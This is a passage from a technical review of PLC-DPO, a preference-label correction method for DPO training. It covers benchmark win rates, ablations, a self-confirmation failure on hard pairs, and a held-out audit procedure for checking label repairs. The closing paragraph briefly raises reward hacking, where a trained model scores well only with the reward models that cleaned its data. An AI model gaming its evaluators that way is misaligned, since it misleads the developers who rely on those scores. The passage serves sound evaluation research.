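| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6% | 49.2% | 34.6% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2% | 48.1% | 48.9% |

On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which the paper describes as comparatively clean, PLC-DPO did about as well as DPO. rDPO ranks second only because of its result on HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF whose chosen responses are better. Without that dataset, rDPO averages 47.1%, which is below DPO, and PLC-DPO averages 55.6%. The rDPO in this comparison may not be the loss from Chowdhury and colleagues, because the paper's description of its baselines cites a method for correcting length bias.

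PLC-DPO has a slight lead over ROPO on UltraFeedback. In runs with three random seeds, it was ahead on two benchmarks and behind on one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a second judge, rated the two almost equally on 200 AlpacaEval 2 questions (56.8% and 56.5%) but favoured PLC-DPO on 80 other questions (61.3% and 55.0%).

Most of the benefit came from flipping. In an ablation on four benchmarks, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the "flipped" state, but only to 57.6% without the "tied" one. The tie weight is only slightly higher for real ties. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.10 for pairs that most annotators called a tie and 0.08 for pairs on which they were unanimous.

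PLC-DPO still performed well with artificial ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equal score, its win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. *RE-PO*, a method that allows only the original label or its reverse, reached 51.6%. In a separate check on such pairs, the "flipped" weight averaged 0.19, compared with 0.13 on ordinary pairs, while the "tied" weight was nearly the same. PLC-DPO therefore seems to handle ties largely by mixing the two preference directions, which partly cancel.

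### Can the model confirm its own mistakes?

The obvious objection to PLC-DPO is that it uses the model being trained to check its own training labels. Once the model has learned a wrong label, the pair's margin is wide and the label looks correct. If the model wrongly ranks the chosen response below the rejected one, the method reverses a correct label and reinforces the mistake.

Cho and colleagues checked this by flipping 20% of the labels at random. The "flipped" weight averaged 0.47 on the altered pairs and 0.20 on the others. Given one altered and one unaltered pair, the altered one had the higher weight 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Extending the period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training left this figure unchanged, so early mistakes did not obviously compound. On unaltered pairs, the "flipped" weight also tended to be higher when an outside reward model scored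 the rejected response above the chosen one. That reward model was not used in training, but it appears to be the one used to judge the main results.

The same measure came out very differently when they flipped the labels of what they call hard pairs:

| Hard-pair labels flipped | Altered pair has the higher "flipped" weight | Pairs for which "flipped" is the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 26% |
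| 10% | 37% | 35% |
| 20% | 49% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 50% |

At the two lowest error rates, PLC-DPO was worse than chance at identifying flipped pairs. With 5% flipped, the "flipped" weight averaged 0.07 on the altered pairs and 0.28 on the rest, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the others. Self-confirmation would produce this pattern. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the figures rise with the error rate and warn that unaltered pairs may contain natural errors. Such errors could explain some of the weight on unaltered pairs, but not why the weight on altered pairs was so low.

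Random flips are easy for this kind of method to detect because they contradict patterns that the model learns from the rest of the data. Errors that fit those patterns, or that occur in pairs the model can't judge, produce no such contradiction. PLC-DPO is therefore a reasonable choice for data with many random flips, but a developer needs evidence from outside the model to handle near misses.

### Checking a repair on close pairs

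The developer can get that evidence by applying the audit's panel procedure to close pairs set aside before any repairs. The developer can use half of these pairs to choose settings such as $\varepsilon$ or the share to drop, and should leave the other half untouched until the final check.

The developer then runs the repair on the held-out pairs and counts its effects on the labels. Suppose the panels find 50 flipped labels, 130 ties and 220 correct labels among the 400 pairs in the final check. If the repair reverses 30 of the flipped labels and 20 of the correct ones, the number of flipped labels falls from 50 to 40. The standard error of that change is about $\sqrt{30+20}$, or 7, so an improvement of 10 could easily be chance. Reversing labels among the 130 ties doesn't change the number of flipped labels and shouldn't count as a success.

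A developer who drops doubtful pairs should count how many correct labels are lost for each wrong one removed, and check whose preferences are lost. *Clean First, Align Later* warns that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints. If annotators split three to two on most of the dropped pairs, the developer may be removing disagreement rather than mistakes.

A method like PLC-DPO also needs a set of judged pairs that stay in the training data. A model can memorise only the labels it trains on, so self-confirmation may not show up on held-out pairs.

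The developer can next compare the trained models on held-out pairs, scoring each vote as minus the logarithm of the probability that the implicit margin gives to the rater's choice and counting a tie vote as half a vote for each side. A model that gives each response 50% on every pair scores 0.69. A model with a margin of 3 on a true tie scores about 1.55 on that pair, so this measure penalises false confidence, which plain accuracy does not. On pairs the panel marked "both acceptable", the developer should also compare how far each model has lowered the probability of the rejected response.

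The comparison needs two baselines, one trained on the original data and one trained after dropping the same number of pairs at random. The random baseline, which PrefCleanBench lacks, shows whether an improvement came from choosing the right pairs or simply from using a smaller dataset. All runs should use the same number of training steps.

People should judge the models' new answers, both by choosing the best and by counting how many are acceptable. If the model trained on the corrected data wins only when scored by the reward models that cleaned that data, it has probably just learned to produce answers that those reward models score highly.
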